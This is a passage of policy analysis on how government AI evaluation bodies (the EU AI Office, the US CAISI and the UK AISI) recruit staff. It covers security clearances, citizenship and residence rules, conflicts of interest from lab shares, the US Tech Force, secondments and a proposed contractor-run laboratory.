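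Brussels is not a major centre of AI research either. Pal said that European experts who stay on the continent or in Britain tend to choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. The Commission offers some telework, along with multilingual schools and family allowances, which may persuade researchers with children. Younger researchers have less reason to go. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer, which had seen their public LinkedIn posts. They may have preferred London, AISI's pay or work that is more research than regulation, but two cases are too few to show which reason mattered, and Grosse-Holz had moved in the opposite direction.

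The Commission has responded mainly by planning more hiring. In November 2025 it wanted another 53 staff to centralise enforcement, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the 40 contract jobs followed in 2026. It isn't clear how much the two plans overlap. Neither would change the grades or the citizenship rule.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said in the Politico report that the office needed more resources, competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. Pay is the hardest of these to change, because the salary scales come from staff rules that cover all the EU institutions. Contracts look easier to change. The Commission already allows contract agents to stay for six years, so it could presumably offer evaluators a first contract of two or three years instead of one. It could also test its best candidates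 before a vacancy arises. These changes would help it recruit researchers who would accept EU pay but can't wait a year for an uncertain job, though they wouldn't attract anyone who wants a lab's salary.

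## Clearance, citizenship and financial-interest rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, 2026, states that employment at the centre requires US citizenship. This applies even to jobs that involve nothing secret. The EU AI Office has a similar rule for contract agents, who must be EU citizens. Some CAISI posts also require a security clearance, which is an official finding, after background checks, that a person may see classified material. A recruit from a frontier lab may also have to sell her shares or stay away from tests that affect their value. AISI accepts applicants of almost any nationality for technical work, but eligibility for some posts depends partly on how long the applicant has lived in Britain.

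### Which evaluations need cleared staff

Most of the work CAISI has published did not require classified information. The GLM-5.2 assessment used a public model, fictional office documents and known browser vulnerabilities, so an engineer without a clearance could have done it.

Evaluators mostly use classified information to decide what to test. To judge whether a model would help a foreign intelligence service break into a power grid, they need to know what that service can already do and which systems it is targeting, and the government learns some of this by spying. American law treats nuclear weapons design as secret no matter who writes it down, so evaluators cannot write a proper answer key for nuclear weapons questions on an ordinary office computer. Results can also be sensitive, for example if a model finds a new way into a military network.

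NIST decides job by job whether to require a security clearance. It advertised for a cyber specialist to connect CAISI's tests with the methods real attackers use and to brief national security officials. Applicants had to hold a current TS/SCI clearance (explained below) because the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". Another notice, copied on the Pharma Diversity Job Board, sets the same condition for a job leading chemical and biological evaluations of language models.

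But NIST listed no clearance requirement for a researcher to test AI models built for biology, even though the duties include analysing what the models' abilities mean for national security. It listed none for the Frontier Assessment post either. The need for a clearance therefore depends more on whether the tester has to read intelligence reports than on the subject of the test.

### From tentative offer to clearance

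The United States has three levels of clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much harm a leak would do. A TS/SCI clearance covers Top Secret material and sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that needs separate permission because it could expose a source or method.

A researcher can apply for a clearance only if an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors her, normally after making a tentative job offer. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, finances, drug use and foreign contacts, and gives her fingerprints. The agency sends the file to investigators, who check records and interview people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). In the next stage, called adjudication,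 officials weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance. Automated checks then continue for as long as she holds it.

Many AI researchers have foreign co-authors, former classmates or spouses, so they may find the questionnaire harder than most applicants do. Foreign contacts don't automatically disqualify anyone, but each one gives an investigator more to check.

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, gives recent clearance times for government staff in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reported figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) for employees of defence contractors.

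| Average time in days | Secret level | Top Secret level |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision, April–June 2026 | 11 | 24 |
| Background investigation alone, all cases, April–June 2026 | 57 | 82 |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Official target for the whole process | 40 | 75 |
| Whole process for contractors, all cases, 2026 | 197 | 243 |

The first two rows also include some public trust jobs, which need no clearance. The contractor figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. More than half of a contractor's wait for Top Secret (126 of 243 days) is adjudication, which starts after the investigators have finished, so hiring more investigators would not shorten that stage.

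All these numbers warrant some caution. GAO checked the clearance data that seven agencies reported for one quarter of 2024 and found 86% of the timeliness figures inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20%. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that made the process look faster than it was. Officials say they have corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards, so any apparent slowdown since then could be partly due to that correction.

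The time taken for a Top Secret investigation, measured over the fastest 90% of cases, fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 days in the spring of 2026. But the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that DCSA's pending cases grew from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter. The council expects a larger backlog to slow later cases.

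The council estimates that about 80% of new staff can start work after a preliminary decision, which rests on the forms, fingerprints and the most revealing record checks, rather than wait for the final one. That estimate is uncertain because only about half of the agencies supplied data. A preliminary decision doesn't necessarily let new staff read classified reports, so it helps least in the posts where NIST wants immediate access.

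### The queue at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends US federal networks, is an example of how vetting can affect a hiring drive. It lost about a third of its staff after President Trump took office in January 2025. MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees* reports that its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in June 2026 that the agency would hire 329 people and expected to have made about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month.

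On September 9, Andersen said that about 250 people had come through screening and hiring and were waiting for their clearances (Smalley 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). ExecutiveGov's *How DHS Is Growing Skilled Cyber, UxS, C-UxS Talent* adds that they held tentative offers. If the June offers went out on time, anyone who received one and was still waiting had waited at least ten weeks. The 250 people were equal to about 11% of CISA's remaining staff of roughly 2,200.

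Nobody has published how many of the 250 gave up. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported on November 25 that CISA had added more than 200 people, but the White House didn't say whether they came from this queue. Earlier that month, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin could not tell a House committee how many fully onboarded employees CISA had, according to Representative James Walkinshaw, the Democrat who asked him (Newsroom America, *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages*, 2026).

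The Performance Accountability Council concedes in general terms that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of vetting. A simple model shows how quickly the losses could mount. If a fraction r of the people in a queue take another job each week, the number left out of N after t weeks is

N × (1 − r)ᵗ.

Suppose 2% of the remaining candidates drop out each week, which is an invented figure. Of 250 candidates, about 233 would remain after the 24 days that a preliminary Top Secret decision takes, 163 after 148 days and 124 after the 243 days that contractors wait. Better candidates probably drop out faster, because a good security engineer gets other offers sooner than a mediocre one, so the average quality of those remaining would also fall.

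The White House has also waived CISA's hiring limits, and the agency expects to take on more than 400 additional people. The extra offers will lengthen the vetting queue unless vetting speeds up. CAISI hires far fewer people, but a small team is less able to absorb delays. If it has one opening for a cleared biologist and the chosen candidate withdraws in the fifth month, it has to start again with someone else's questionnaire.

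### Why CAISI hires only citizens

In the United States, citizenship restrictions on federal jobs are separate from clearance requirements. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on non-citizens in the competitive civil service, partly because the foreign-policy aims used to defend it were outside the responsibilities of the agency that imposed it. President Ford restored the ban by executive order three months later. Congress's annual spending laws also forbid agencies to pay most non-citizens who work in the continental United States, with exceptions that include permanent residents seeking citizenship.

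An agency can make an excepted appointment of a non-citizen only if it can find no qualified citizen. This test is harder to meet than the one for direct hire, because a single qualified citizen rules out the exception. The executive order probably doesn't cover the specially paid expert posts, since they fall outside the competitive service, but the spending law would still apply to them. CAISI's statement mentions no exceptions.

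The argument for the rule is that it reduces the risk of espionage. CAISI's evaluators work with unreleased models and learn how to defeat safeguards before the companies have fixed them. A foreign government could try to obtain this knowledge by threatening an employee's relatives in that country. A government can reasonably think the average risk is higher for people whose families live under a hostile regime, although citizens have also spied for foreign powers.

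The argument for requiring citizenship is strongest where the job involves classified material, but there the clearance process already examines each applicant and is open to non-citizens only in rare and limited cases. The Frontier Assessment post lists no clearance, so the citizenship rule takes the place of closer vetting. It would exclude a Canadian who had spent six years at Anthropic with access to the same models, but it admits any citizen who passes the ordinary suitability checks. The labs employ many foreign researchers, so excluding them from CAISI protects the companies' secrets only a little. The rule does somewhat more to protect the government's own information, such as which weaknesses officials are worried about.

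### Nationality and residence at AISI

AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or permission to stay in Britain indefinitely. CAISI can't hire a British engineer for the kind of model-testing job that an American can get at AISI in London.

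AISI staff also test models before release, so the companies evidently accept that foreign nationals may be on the team. This is the best available evidence against applying the American ban to unclassified posts, but it isn't conclusive, because a successful spy would go undetected.

Not every AISI role needs vetting, which has three main levels in Britain. The lightest is a Counter Terrorism Check. Security Clearance (SC) allows regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV), which includes a long interview about the candidate's private life, allows regular access to top secret material. AISI tells applicants that a Counter Terrorism Check or SC usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and DV usually ten or more. It doesn't tell them how long the checks take, so it's hard to say whether British candidates wait less than American ones.

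Residence rules and nationality rules exclude different people. An Indian researcher who has just finished a four-year doctorate in Edinburgh has lived in Britain long enough for SC, while a British citizen who spent the same four years at a lab in San Francisco may not qualify, even though he is the sort of person AISI would like to recruit back to Britain. The residence rule exists because investigators can check records and interview neighbours much more easily in Britain than in a country whose authorities may not respond.

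The rule applies to some research jobs. IT Jobs Watch carried an AISI advertisement for a research scientist to study where AI is heading and brief ministers' officials. The post required SC and a willingness to undergo DV later. AISI is open on nationality, but an applicant who arrived in the UK last year would have little chance of getting a job like that.

The residence requirement also fits badly with AISI's 24-month appointments. Someone who moved to Britain to take one would complete two years' residence at about the time her contract ended. She could spend her whole term on unclassified work and leave just as she became eligible for classified work that does not require DV. She would not be eligible for DV unless she stayed for most of another decade.

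### From qualified people to eligible ones

For years, students on temporary visas have earned more than half of American doctorates in computer science. This is only a rough guide to the nationality of AI evaluators, because some of those graduates later become citizens, others leave the country, and many good engineers don't have a doctorate. Even so, a citizens-only rule clearly excludes a large part of the field.

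The table below is illustrative and uses invented percentages. It starts with 1,000 people in each country who have the skills to be evaluators. In the American rows, 45% are citizens, 40% are citizens who could get a clearance and 2% already hold TS/SCI. In the British rows, 98% meet the nationality rule, 75% could also get SC and 35% could get DV. In every row, 80% of those eligible have no lab shares or would accept the restrictions on them, and 10% of that group would take the job at the salary offered.

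| Type of post | Eligible | Also accept the share rules | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, no clearance | 450 | 360 | 36 |
| CAISI, must be able to get a clearance | 400 | 320 | 32 |
| CAISI, must already hold TS/SCI | 20 | 16 | 1 or 2 |
| AISI, no vetting | 980 | 784 | 78 |
| AISI, SC | 750 | 600 | 60 |
| AISI, DV | 350 | 280 | 28 |

On these numbers, dropping the citizenship rule would more than double CAISI's pool for unclassified posts but add nobody to the pool for posts that require a current clearance. Doubling the share of people who would accept the salary, from a tenth to a fifth, would bring the pool for those cleared posts to about three people. Requiring applicants to already hold a clearance shrinks the pool far more than the citizenship rule or the salary does.

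The 2% is the most important guess in the table, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. It is surely higher among offensive cyber specialists, because many of them learned their trade in the military or at an intelligence agency, so NIST's condition may be quite reasonable for them. The condition seems to hinder hiring much more for the person who leads chemical and biological tests of language models, since few people have that experience and many of them got it at universities or labs.

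### Shares in the labs

Evaluators who come from a frontier lab often hold equity in it. CAISI's technical staff file a financial disclosure form, OGE-450, soon after starting and again every year. A careful candidate would discuss her equity with NIST's ethics office before resigning from the lab, because she files the first form only after she has changed jobs.

The main rule, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take a substantial part in a particular matter that she knows will directly and predictably affect her own finances. Shares owned by her spouse or minor children count as hers. An assessment of one company's model would very probably be a particular matter, while research on how to calculate error bars would not.

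She can comply by recusing herself from work that affects her shares, but at CAISI that could leave her with little to do. An engineer with Anthropic shares couldn't test Claude. She might also have to avoid the GLM-5.2 assessment, which compared the Chinese model with Claude, because a finding that a rival had caught up might lower the value of her shares. In a small team, her colleagues would then have to cover most of her job.

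Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, up to a limit long set at $15,000 for matters that involve particular companies. This can help someone with a little stock in Google's parent company, but not someone whose employer hasn't listed on a stock exchange. The agency may also grant a waiver if it decides that the interest is too small to affect the official's judgement, though few early employees of a successful lab would have so small an interest.

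Otherwise she can sell her shares, though shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell quickly because the company usually controls when and to whom they can be sold. The tax bill could also be large, but if the Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate of divestiture before the sale, she can put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days and postpone the capital gains tax until she sells those.

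Suppose her shares cost $100,000 and are now worth $1.1 million. At the top federal rate of 20%, ignoring surcharges and state taxes, she would owe $200,000 on the gain. The certificate defers that tax, so she can reinvest the whole $1.1 million. The deferral doesn't cover stock taxed as salary, and it doesn't compensate her for the shares' future growth. If she expects the shares to double in two years, selling them means giving up an expected gain of $1.1 million, minus whatever the funds earn. That is several times her government salary, so the pay ceiling may be a minor issue for candidates like her.

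Even if a new employee sells her shares in her former employer, US federal ethics rules generally bar her from specific matters involving that company for a year after she left it, unless the agency authorises her to take part. Someone on a two-year tour could spend half of it unable to test the models she knows best.

British civil servants must declare shareholdings they could profit from through their official position, and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. They may not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. The American principle is much the same, but Britain doesn't appear to offer an equivalent of the American tax deferral, so a forced sale could cost an AISI recruit more.

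Financial-interest rules exist to stop the industry from capturing its examiners. An evaluator makes dozens of small choices about prompts, time limits and which failures to count, and a shareholder could tilt a result through these choices without recording anything false, perhaps without even noticing. The restriction on shares has the best justification of any in this section for a body whose private tests outsiders have to take on trust, even though it falls hardest on the most experienced recruits.

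Section 208 is weakest on future employment, because it treats a possible next employer's interests as the evaluator's own only once she is negotiating for a job or has arranged one. An evaluator who has sold all her shares but hopes to return to a lab in 18 months still has a reason to favor that lab, and she has nothing to report on the disclosure form.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Several changes would need no new law. The simplest would be to reword the job notices for CAISI's evaluators. NIST could ask only that applicants be able to "obtain and maintain" a TS/SCI clearance, as it did when it advertised for a manager to protect its research from foreign interference. In the illustration above, that raises the number of people who would take the job from one or two to 32.

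Someone who already holds a clearance can move between jobs quickly. Within the Defense Department (now officially the Department of War), DCSA approves such transfers in about two days. A new Top Secret case takes about five months, even among the fastest 90%. CAISI therefore has to hire someone who is already cleared if it needs an intelligence report read next week, but it can probably wait for a new clearance if the job will last for years.

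Agencies can also grant interim access to some classified material while the investigation continues. The risk is that investigators find something serious after the employee has already seen the material. Interim access is therefore easier to defend for Secret material than for compartmented intelligence, which NIST's cleared posts involve.

CAISI could instead let recruits start on unclassified work once they pass the preliminary checks. This would suit CAISI better than most agencies. A new cyber evaluator could spend her first five months improving ExploitBench or testing open-weight models, and would be much less likely to drop out than a candidate waiting without pay. If she then failed the investigation, NIST would have an employee who couldn't do the job it hired her for, although the unclassified teams could presumably use her.

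An agency could go further and split the team. Uncleared engineers would build the test software and try it on harmless tasks, and a few cleared colleagues would add the secret tasks and run them on a classified network. AISI could do the same with foreign staff who haven't lived in Britain long enough for clearance. Mistakes would be hard to find, because the engineer who wrote the software would not be allowed to read the logs from the classified runs. At least one cleared person would therefore have to understand the code well enough to debug it alone. A split team could work with one or two such people, but it would depend heavily on them staying.

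None of this would have helped CAISI in the autumn of 2026, because at the end of September NIST listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. Vetting normally starts only after a tentative offer, so the pause won't shorten anyone's wait when hiring resumes.

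## Short terms of service, secondments and outside laboratories

CAISI's teams weren't hiring at the end of September 2026, but people can do technical work for a government without joining its permanent staff. Some take a government post for a year or two, which is what Michael Kratsios meant by "tours of duty". Others come on secondment from a university or company. An agency can also pay a contractor to run a laboratory whose staff aren't civil servants.

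### The US Tech Force

OPM announced the US Tech Force on December 15, 2025, aiming to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, to work in federal agencies for two years. OPM's launch statement lists 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI but not Anthropic. The companies offer training, nominate some of their managers for government service and promise to consider former fellows for jobs.

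The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, issued its own rules for the scheme in March 2026. Under its *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), fellows hold excepted appointments under Schedule A's clause for approved fellowships. They serve up to two years, which the department may extend to four, and have no right to a federal job afterwards. Most enter at GS-14. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, so the scheme pays no better than NIST's ordinary bands.

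The law doesn't require an agency to advertise these posts, but OPM advertises them and applies veterans' preference. Applicants take a standard coding test and then go through a résumé check and technical interviews. Those who pass go on OPM's shared lists. The coding test is weak evidence of whether someone can design an experiment.

The original target was 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026. The early counts in this table come from FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios touts ‘incredible’ interest in Tech Force* and *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, and the later ones from its *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

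| Date | Stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Had expressed interest | More than 35,000 |
| April 2026 | Had passed OPM's vetting | Just over 700 |
| May 2026 | Had started work | 10, of about 200 hired |
| June 2026 | Had started work | About 60 |
| November 2026 | Had started work | About 500 |

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in November that the programme was "going really well", and his office still expects to reach 1,000 fellows. The programme has already placed about twice as many people as the 2023–24 hiring drive did in its first year. But agencies have to pay the fellows from their own budgets, which has limited demand. The Energy Department wanted ten developers and could afford two, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. More than 100 people applied for one of those posts and around 175 for the other.

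Few of the 500, if any, seem to evaluate frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the scheme concentrates on modernising the government's computer systems and omits AI evaluation from its list of project types. Commerce's rules list building and introducing AI systems, along with software, data, cybersecurity and product management. These rules would still allow CAISI to take a fellow to build test software. The institute argues that adding evaluation to the list of project types would help recruitment, because the work is hard to find outside government.

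The Presidential Innovation Fellows program, a smaller and older scheme, is sending two people to NIST. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* lists them among 17 experienced technologists who will each spend a year at an agency, though the announcement doesn't place the two at CAISI.

### Keeping a company's stock while in government

The Tech Force also wants more than 100 experienced managers from its partner companies, who would take unpaid leave instead of resigning. Much of their pay comes as restricted stock units, which are shares promised by the company and handed over in instalments while the person works there. Someone who resigns loses the remaining instalments. Section 209 of title 18 bans outside pay for government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether staff on leave could keep receiving their shares.

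Employees on leave from a company to work in government can generally keep receiving stock that they were awarded earlier for their work at the company, if it is delivered on the company's usual schedule. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded that such stock is generally not payment for government work. The department's lawyers asked whether there was "an intentional, direct link" between the stock and the government service. They considered, among other things, how much business the company does with the agency, whether the employee could influence the government on its behalf, and whether the company would treat people on other kinds of leave the same way.

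Suppose a company awards an engineer $600,000 of stock in twelve equal quarterly instalments. (The amount is invented, but the lawyers considered this schedule.) If the stock kept vesting during a year in government, she would receive $200,000 of it, at its original value, on top of a federal salary somewhat below $200,000. The special pay clause in H.R. 9363 would add at most $95,000 a year to a CAISI salary, so leave with continued vesting would do more than the bill to close the pay gap, at no cost to the taxpayer. But an evaluator on leave from a frontier lab would be receiving money from a company that CAISI tests.

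The opinion's assumptions fit evaluators poorly. OPM asked the lawyers to assume that each employee would stay out of any matter affecting her own company, which would rule out much of the work at CAISI. The lawyers also assumed that the company was large, publicly traded and diversified, and they set aside the complications of start-up stock, so an engineer at a privately held lab would still need advice on her own case.

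Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that several ethics lawyers objected to the whole arrangement. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said he would have refused to let someone with AI stock advise the government on AI. Michael Fallings, a lawyer in private practice, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. OPM countered that most of the workforce is in the private sector and needless barriers have kept productive people out of government.

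OPM has a good case for an engineer who replaces an old benefits system, because she can easily avoid decisions about her employer. The case is weak for evaluators from the labs, who can't avoid such decisions. CAISI could do better with managers from partner companies that don't sell frontier models, such as Docusign or Uber. They would know less about frontier models but could run an engineering team with far fewer conflicts of interest.

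### A reserve of part-time technologists

Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" whose members would keep their private-sector jobs. He wrote the proposal for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. Reservists would become special government employees, an existing category of staff who work for the government up to 130 days a year. Mahmood wants Congress to give the Pentagon $100 million for a pilot, to cover reservists' pay and security clearances. He says the Pentagon could start a smaller version under existing law.

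In 130 days, about half a working year, a reservist would have time for several jobs the size of the GLM-5.2 assessment, which took CAISI about three weeks. Paying for clearances ahead of time may be the most useful part, because CAISI could call on an already cleared biologist for a classified test instead of waiting five months for a new clearance.

The criminal law on financial conflicts also covers special government employees, so a lab researcher in the reserve would face much the same limits as one on leave. A university biologist or a security consultant would usually have fewer conflicts. But Mahmood designed the pilot to help the Pentagon adopt AI, and Congress doesn't appear to have funded it.

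### Guest researchers and secondments

In December 2025 CAISI invited AI experts to register their interest in working with it as federal employees, as guest researchers or through collaborations with nonprofits. A guest researcher normally works in a government laboratory under an agreement while another institution pays their salary. The invitation set no terms for pay, length of stay, ownership of results or publication, so each guest would have to settle these with NIST.

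The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the main US law on secondments, lets an agency borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, and the two employers can share the cost, as Mahmood explains. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more. A professor can stay on her university's payroll throughout, so her salary need not follow the federal pay scale. The National Science Foundation has long used the Act to bring in academics, some on salaries above the federal maximum.

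The Act doesn't cover companies, so CAISI can't use it to borrow anyone from a frontier lab. The Pentagon can borrow company staff through its Public-Private Talent Exchange, which Mahmood wants Congress to open to AI posts across the government. University researchers are less likely to hold shares in the labs, which partly makes up for the exclusion, but fewer of them have worked on the largest models, which is the harder problem for CAISI.

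Who owns and may publish the results depends on the person's legal status. Work that federal employees, including Tech Force fellows, do as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States, so anyone may reuse it once it is published, but the agency decides whether to publish it. The rights of a guest or a seconded professor depend on her agreement. After White House officials reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing assessments in June 2026, a professor who needs papers for her career would be wise to get a written right to publish before she starts.

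### A laboratory run by a contractor

A bigger change would be to move much of the work outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce sponsor a federally funded research and development centre for AI. A university or other organisation runs such a centre under a long-term contract and employs its staff, as Caltech does at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

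The federation's argument is partly about pay. It estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A contractor can pay more than the cap. The federation also notes that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university posts, at much lower salaries, for more research freedom. It thinks a laboratory that let them publish would attract people who would never join the civil service.

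The federation suggests two possible sizes for the laboratory. The smaller would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the larger to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which has roughly 700 staff and costs about $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per person for everything, including computing and buildings, which would not pay for many people at AI company salaries. If the smaller laboratory had 60 people and $30 million a year, it would have $500,000 per person. A contractor could hire some very good evaluators with that, but $30 million is three times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026.

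| Arrangement | Legal status | Who pays | Length | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force | Federal employee | The agency, though a company's stock may keep vesting | Two years, four at most | The agency |
| Proposed reserve | Special government employee | The Pentagon, in the pilot | Up to 130 days a year | The agency |
| Secondment under the Act | Borrowed from a university or nonprofit | Shared by agreement | Two years, four at most | Depends on the agreement |
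| CAISI guest researcher | Set by agreement with NIST | No public terms | No public terms | No public terms |
| National AI Laboratory | Contractor's employee | Commerce, through the contract | No fixed term needed | Depends on the contract |

One weakness of a new laboratory is the time it takes to set up. Recent centres have taken about 18 months, and Commerce took 17 months to go from the first notice to a contract for its existing cybersecurity centre. If Commerce gave notice in January 2027, the new laboratory would open in mid-2028 and only then begin testing models in earnest.

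Critics of contracting worry that the government would come to depend on experts it doesn't employ. Federal rules partly address this by requiring an agency to have enough expertise to judge a centre's work before sponsoring one. The federation wants CAISI to oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it. CAISI would therefore still need good evaluators, who would have an obvious reason to move to the laboratory if it paid twice as much. Commerce would have to use some form of special pay for the overseers as well, or it could be left with nobody able to check the laboratory's work.

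Public accountability would probably be weaker too. Freedom of information law covers an agency's records but generally not a contractor's own files. The federation acknowledges past complaints that agencies renewed such contracts with too little openness and that centres drifted beyond their missions. When the Energy Department tightened its supervision, others complained of micromanagement.

A contract with an outside laboratory could include a promise of publication, which a civil servant's job doesn't. A White House official would find it harder to overrule a signed contract than to give CAISI an instruction. But Commerce would still control the laboratory's budget, and the protection would depend on the terms Commerce's lawyers agreed to, since they could insist on reviewing every paper before publication.

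### Willing candidates, and candidates who can do the work

On November 9, 2026, speakers at the National Academy of Public Administration's conference in Washington said many people want to work in government. MeriTalk reported that Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, said roughly 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in public service through her organisation. Arun Gupta's NobleReach Foundation, which also recruits for the Tech Force, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first fellowship cohort. Later cohorts drew 1,300 and then 3,000 applicants.

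Anastasoff disputed the idea that pay alone keeps experienced technologists out of government. She asked whether agencies could hire an interested candidate within two months. Even the Tech Force has struggled to hire that quickly. Its first application round closed on February 2, and only about ten people had started by May.

These figures, along with the Energy Department's 275 or so applicants for two posts, are good evidence that many technologists would consider a government job, but much weaker evidence about evaluators. Registering interest takes little effort, and someone who signed up with Anastasoff may also be among the Tech Force's 35,000. Her organisation also recruits for state governments. Both speakers run organisations that place technologists in public service, so they have reason to emphasise the supply of candidates. NobleReach's growth could as easily come from better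 publicity or a poor job market for young programmers as from a new wish to serve.

The Tech Force offers a rough idea of how many interested people end up in post. It had about 500 people at work by November for the 35,000 who had expressed interest by January, or one in 70. At that rate, 11,000 registrations would yield about 160 hires. (The ratio reflects agencies' budgets and slow paperwork as well as the candidates' ability, and some of the 500 may have come forward after January.)

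Those hires would mostly be general engineers. OPM's first two lists of Tech Force candidates had 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, and the third, with 163 names, included product managers. NIST wanted its Frontier Assessment recruit to develop new ways of evaluating AI and run machine-learning experiments. Some people on OPM's lists could surely learn to do this, but the published figures don't show how many already can.

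### When the term ends

Short terms also mean that people leave just as they become most useful. Suppose CAISI had 20 evaluators on two-year terms and needed five months to replace each one. Each post would be full for 24 months and then empty for five, so three or four of the 20 would be vacant at any time. With four-year terms, about two would be vacant. CAISI could avoid most of these vacancies by vetting successors early, since it would know each leaving date in advance. The departing evaluators' knowledge of the tests would be harder to replace.

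Defenders of short terms don't see every departure as a loss. Kupor told GovCIO Media & Research that he wants "a fluid career track" between government and industry, and Gupta said he would celebrate fellows who left as well as those who stayed. That makes sense for young engineers, most of whom would never have committed to 30 years in government. But an evaluation team also needs a few people who stay, and the Tech Force doesn't supply them.

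The government could at least make it easier for good fellows to stay. The Institute for Law & AI suggests an executive order that would let agencies hire former fellows into permanent posts without a new competition, as they already can with returning Peace Corps volunteers. A House bill with a similar aim, described in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026), will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Neither measure would raise pay, so fellows with the best outside offers would still tend to leave.

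Many of those offers would come from companies in the scheme, which have promised to consider former fellows. This is a harmless benefit for someone who spends two years modernising tax software, but it adds to an evaluator's temptation to go easy on a possible next employer. Supporters can fairly reply that permanent staff also leave for the labs, and that people who have worked on both sides make better testers. CAISI could reduce the risk by pairing each short-term evaluator with a permanent colleague who checks her work, but it would need enough permanent staff.
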